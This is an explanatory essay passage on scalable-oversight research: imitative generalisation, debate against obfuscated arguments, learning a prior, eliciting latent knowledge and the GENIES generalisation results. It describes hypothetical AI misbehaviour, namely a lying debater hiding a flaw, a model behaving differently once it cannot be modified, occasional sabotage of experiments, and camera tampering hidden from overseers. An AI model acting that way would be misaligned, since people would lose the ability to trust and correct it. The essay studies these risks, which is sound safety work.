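The snow rule fits the labelled photos best, but people find it so implausible that the description of a wolf-like dog is chosen instead. People who follow that description can recognise a husky on grass. The final model then only has to copy their labels on photos of the same kind, so it doesn't have to generalise from snowy photos to grassy ones.

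The prior counts only once, but every photo adds to the score for fit. If the probabilities stayed the same, the snow rule would have the higher total score once there were 168 labelled photos. Better instructions, perhaps mentioning the ears and tail, could prevent this by helping people label the photos more accurately. The method therefore needs a readable description that predicts the data almost as well as anything a network could learn.

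For Klingon, Christiano suggests training a helper model to explain phrases to people, who use the explanations to guess the next word. The helper scores higher when they guess better. People could then use the helper to judge translations. Christiano called the scheme a "vague hope". A commenter pointed out that the helper might tell people that the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", and they would guess correctly without learning what any of the text meant.

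### What the judge would gain

Imitative generalisation could give the judge the honest debater's grounds for suspecting an obfuscated argument, which debate alone often can't convey. In her interview with Filan, Barnes explained that researchers would go through the data once and keep the lessons, so the debaters wouldn't have to argue about the training examples each time. A debate could then end in either a reasoning step or a claim that "stuff we learned from data says this".

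Suppose the honest debater solves a physics problem using energy and the liar uses forces. There are two possible answers, and each debater defends one. The background knowledge includes the fact that, on problems like this, arguments from energy are right 95% of the time and arguments from forces 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that the honest debater is right is

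(0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 93%.

The judge still can't tell which step of the liar's argument is false, but now has a good reason to doubt the conclusion.

This works only if the success rates apply to arguments in debates. If they come from people trying to solve the problems, they may be far too high for arguments that a liar chose in order to mislead. A liar could also look for a misleading argument from energy. The background knowledge would therefore have to cover dishonest arguments as well as physics.

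### When the background knowledge is too large to read

Instructions for recognising dogs might fit on a few pages, but a model's knowledge of a whole science won't. *Notes on learning the prior* (2022) considers background knowledge the size of a library. A person may be able to use a library to answer one question, by looking up the relevant passages or having two debaters cite them. Judging how plausible the whole library is seems much harder, because a person can consider only a few statements at once.

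The chance that every statement in a library is true may be tiny even if each one is very likely. That is not a problem in itself, because the method only has to compare one library with another. But statements in a real library depend on each other, so people can't calculate this chance by multiplying the statements' individual probabilities.

Checking statements in pairs doesn't solve this. In a slight variation on an example from *Notes on learning the prior*, someone rolls a four-sided die. One statement is that the result is 1 or 2, and another is that it is 1 or 3. The third statement has two versions.

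| | Third statement: "2 or 3" | Third statement: "1 or 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one statement is true | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that any two are both true | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that all three are true | 0% | 25% |

A person who checks only single statements and pairs can't tell these cases apart. A dishonest debater could use the pairs as evidence that all three statements might be true, even when that is impossible.

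Here the honest debater can list the four results. But the same thing can happen with any number of statements. Suppose someone tosses 99 coins. There is one statement for each coin, that it landed heads, and a hundredth, that the number of tails is odd. Any 99 of these statements can be true together, but all 100 can't.

*Notes on learning the prior* describes a reason, given by Irving, Rohin Shah and Hubinger, to doubt that it would help to divide the library into unrelated groups of statements and judge each group separately. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of small changes. Each sentence is closely related to the next, so there is no clear place to separate the groups, even though the first and last sentences are unrelated.

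### The hidden flaw returns

Christiano proposed using debate to help people assess a large body of background knowledge. But the claim that everything important in that body of knowledge is true combines many smaller claims, and a liar can hide a flaw among them.

Testing the library against data catches some of these flaws, because false statements usually make its predictions worse. It won't catch an error that affects only new situations. For example, a library about running a power station might contain one false sentence about what to do when a particular alarm sounds. If that alarm has never sounded, the sentence doesn't affect the score, and the error won't matter until someone needs the advice.

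*Notes on learning the prior* suggests two possible solutions. Researchers could learn which patterns of dependence make obfuscated arguments possible and keep those patterns out of the background knowledge. Or they could prove that any argument exploiting these patterns has a much simpler counterargument. Either would be progress on the problem of obfuscated arguments itself, so imitative generalisation doesn't avoid that problem when it uses debate in this way.

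### Reading the network instead

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes told Filan that it would be horribly inefficient to write out everything learned by AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and that people wouldn't understand the result. She compared this to a blind person labelling photos from written instructions, who would have to work through each image pixel by pixel.

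Her alternative is a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do, for example that neuron 327 detects dog ears. People would judge whether the network and the notes make sense together. If the part that detects huskies depended only on a part that detects snow, they would be suspicious. But this works only if the notes are right. Someone could label the snow detector "husky detector", and the detector would work just as well on the original photos.

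The instruction "copy the answers of this large network" might predict the data better than any readable description. Choosing it would leave people with a network they still don't understand. Barnes said people's priors would have to count heavily against this instruction, and she didn't know how to represent knowledge so that a more readable alternative could be chosen instead. Irving thought the background knowledge would probably be something like the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In that case, success would depend on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

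The final model could also copy people successfully in tests and still cause trouble later. *Notes on learning the prior* points out that it might learn to recognise when nobody can modify it any more, and behave differently from then on.

In 2021, Barnes said that she and Christiano had a promising direction but nothing yet that seemed likely to work. Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the underlying problem using a model that predicts what cameras will show. For some plans, the predicted footage looks good only because the plan involves tampering with the cameras. The model may have information about the tampering, and the problem is how to get it to report that information to people. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since formalised the problem using causal diagrams. This makes proposed solutions easier to analyse, but it isn't evidence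 that imitative generalisation works.

### Do models already generalise well enough?

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate safety case sketch, suggested in 2025 that the problem may be less serious in practice. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate, he wrote that experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect that models trained on questions people can check will also give usable answers to looser ones, such as which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol. If he is right, debate's role is to make this generalisation more reliable, and its practical value depends on how much the extra training costs.

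Suppose a model gives good advice on 90% of such questions, debate training would raise this to 95%, and each piece of bad advice wastes $2,000. The training is then worth up to $100 per question. Developers who judge debate by this average benefit could accept it even if it sometimes failed against obfuscated arguments.

This calculation leaves out rare disasters. If the model also sabotaged one experiment in 100,000, at a cost of $100 million each time, the expected loss would be $1,000 per question. Someone who asked it 1,000 questions would have a 99% chance of never seeing this happen. Experience with a model can show that its answers are usually useful, but it is much weaker evidence about failures this rare.

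It is also hard to use data to distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that predicts what people will believe. Suppose doctors label 1,000 scans and get 30 wrong. A model that always reports the truth matches 970 of the labels, while a model that predicts the doctors' answers could match all 1,000. Training on the labels therefore favours the second model, although both would do equally well on the 970 scans that the doctors got right. Barnes similarly told Filan that mistakes in the training data favour a model that reasons about how people will score it.

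Some experimental evidence supports this concern. *New paper shows truthfulness & instruction-following don't generalize by default* describes GENIES, a set of 15 especially difficult tests of whether training carries over to a different kind of question. The best method beat a standard fine-tuning method by only 8%, and did no better on the most extreme changes. The post's explanation is that many other patterns resemble truthfulness in the training data, and a model may learn one of those instead.

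These results count against assuming that truthfulness will generalise on its own. They are weaker evidence against Pfau's view, because GENIES used older models and the researchers selected the hardest cases. But Pfau relied on general experience with models and gave no measurements.

The 2026 experiments that trained debaters on maths problems don't settle the question either. They showed that debate can improve accuracy on problems with known answers, but didn't measure whether the improvement carries over to questions like Pfau's, or what it would take to make answers to those questions more reliable.
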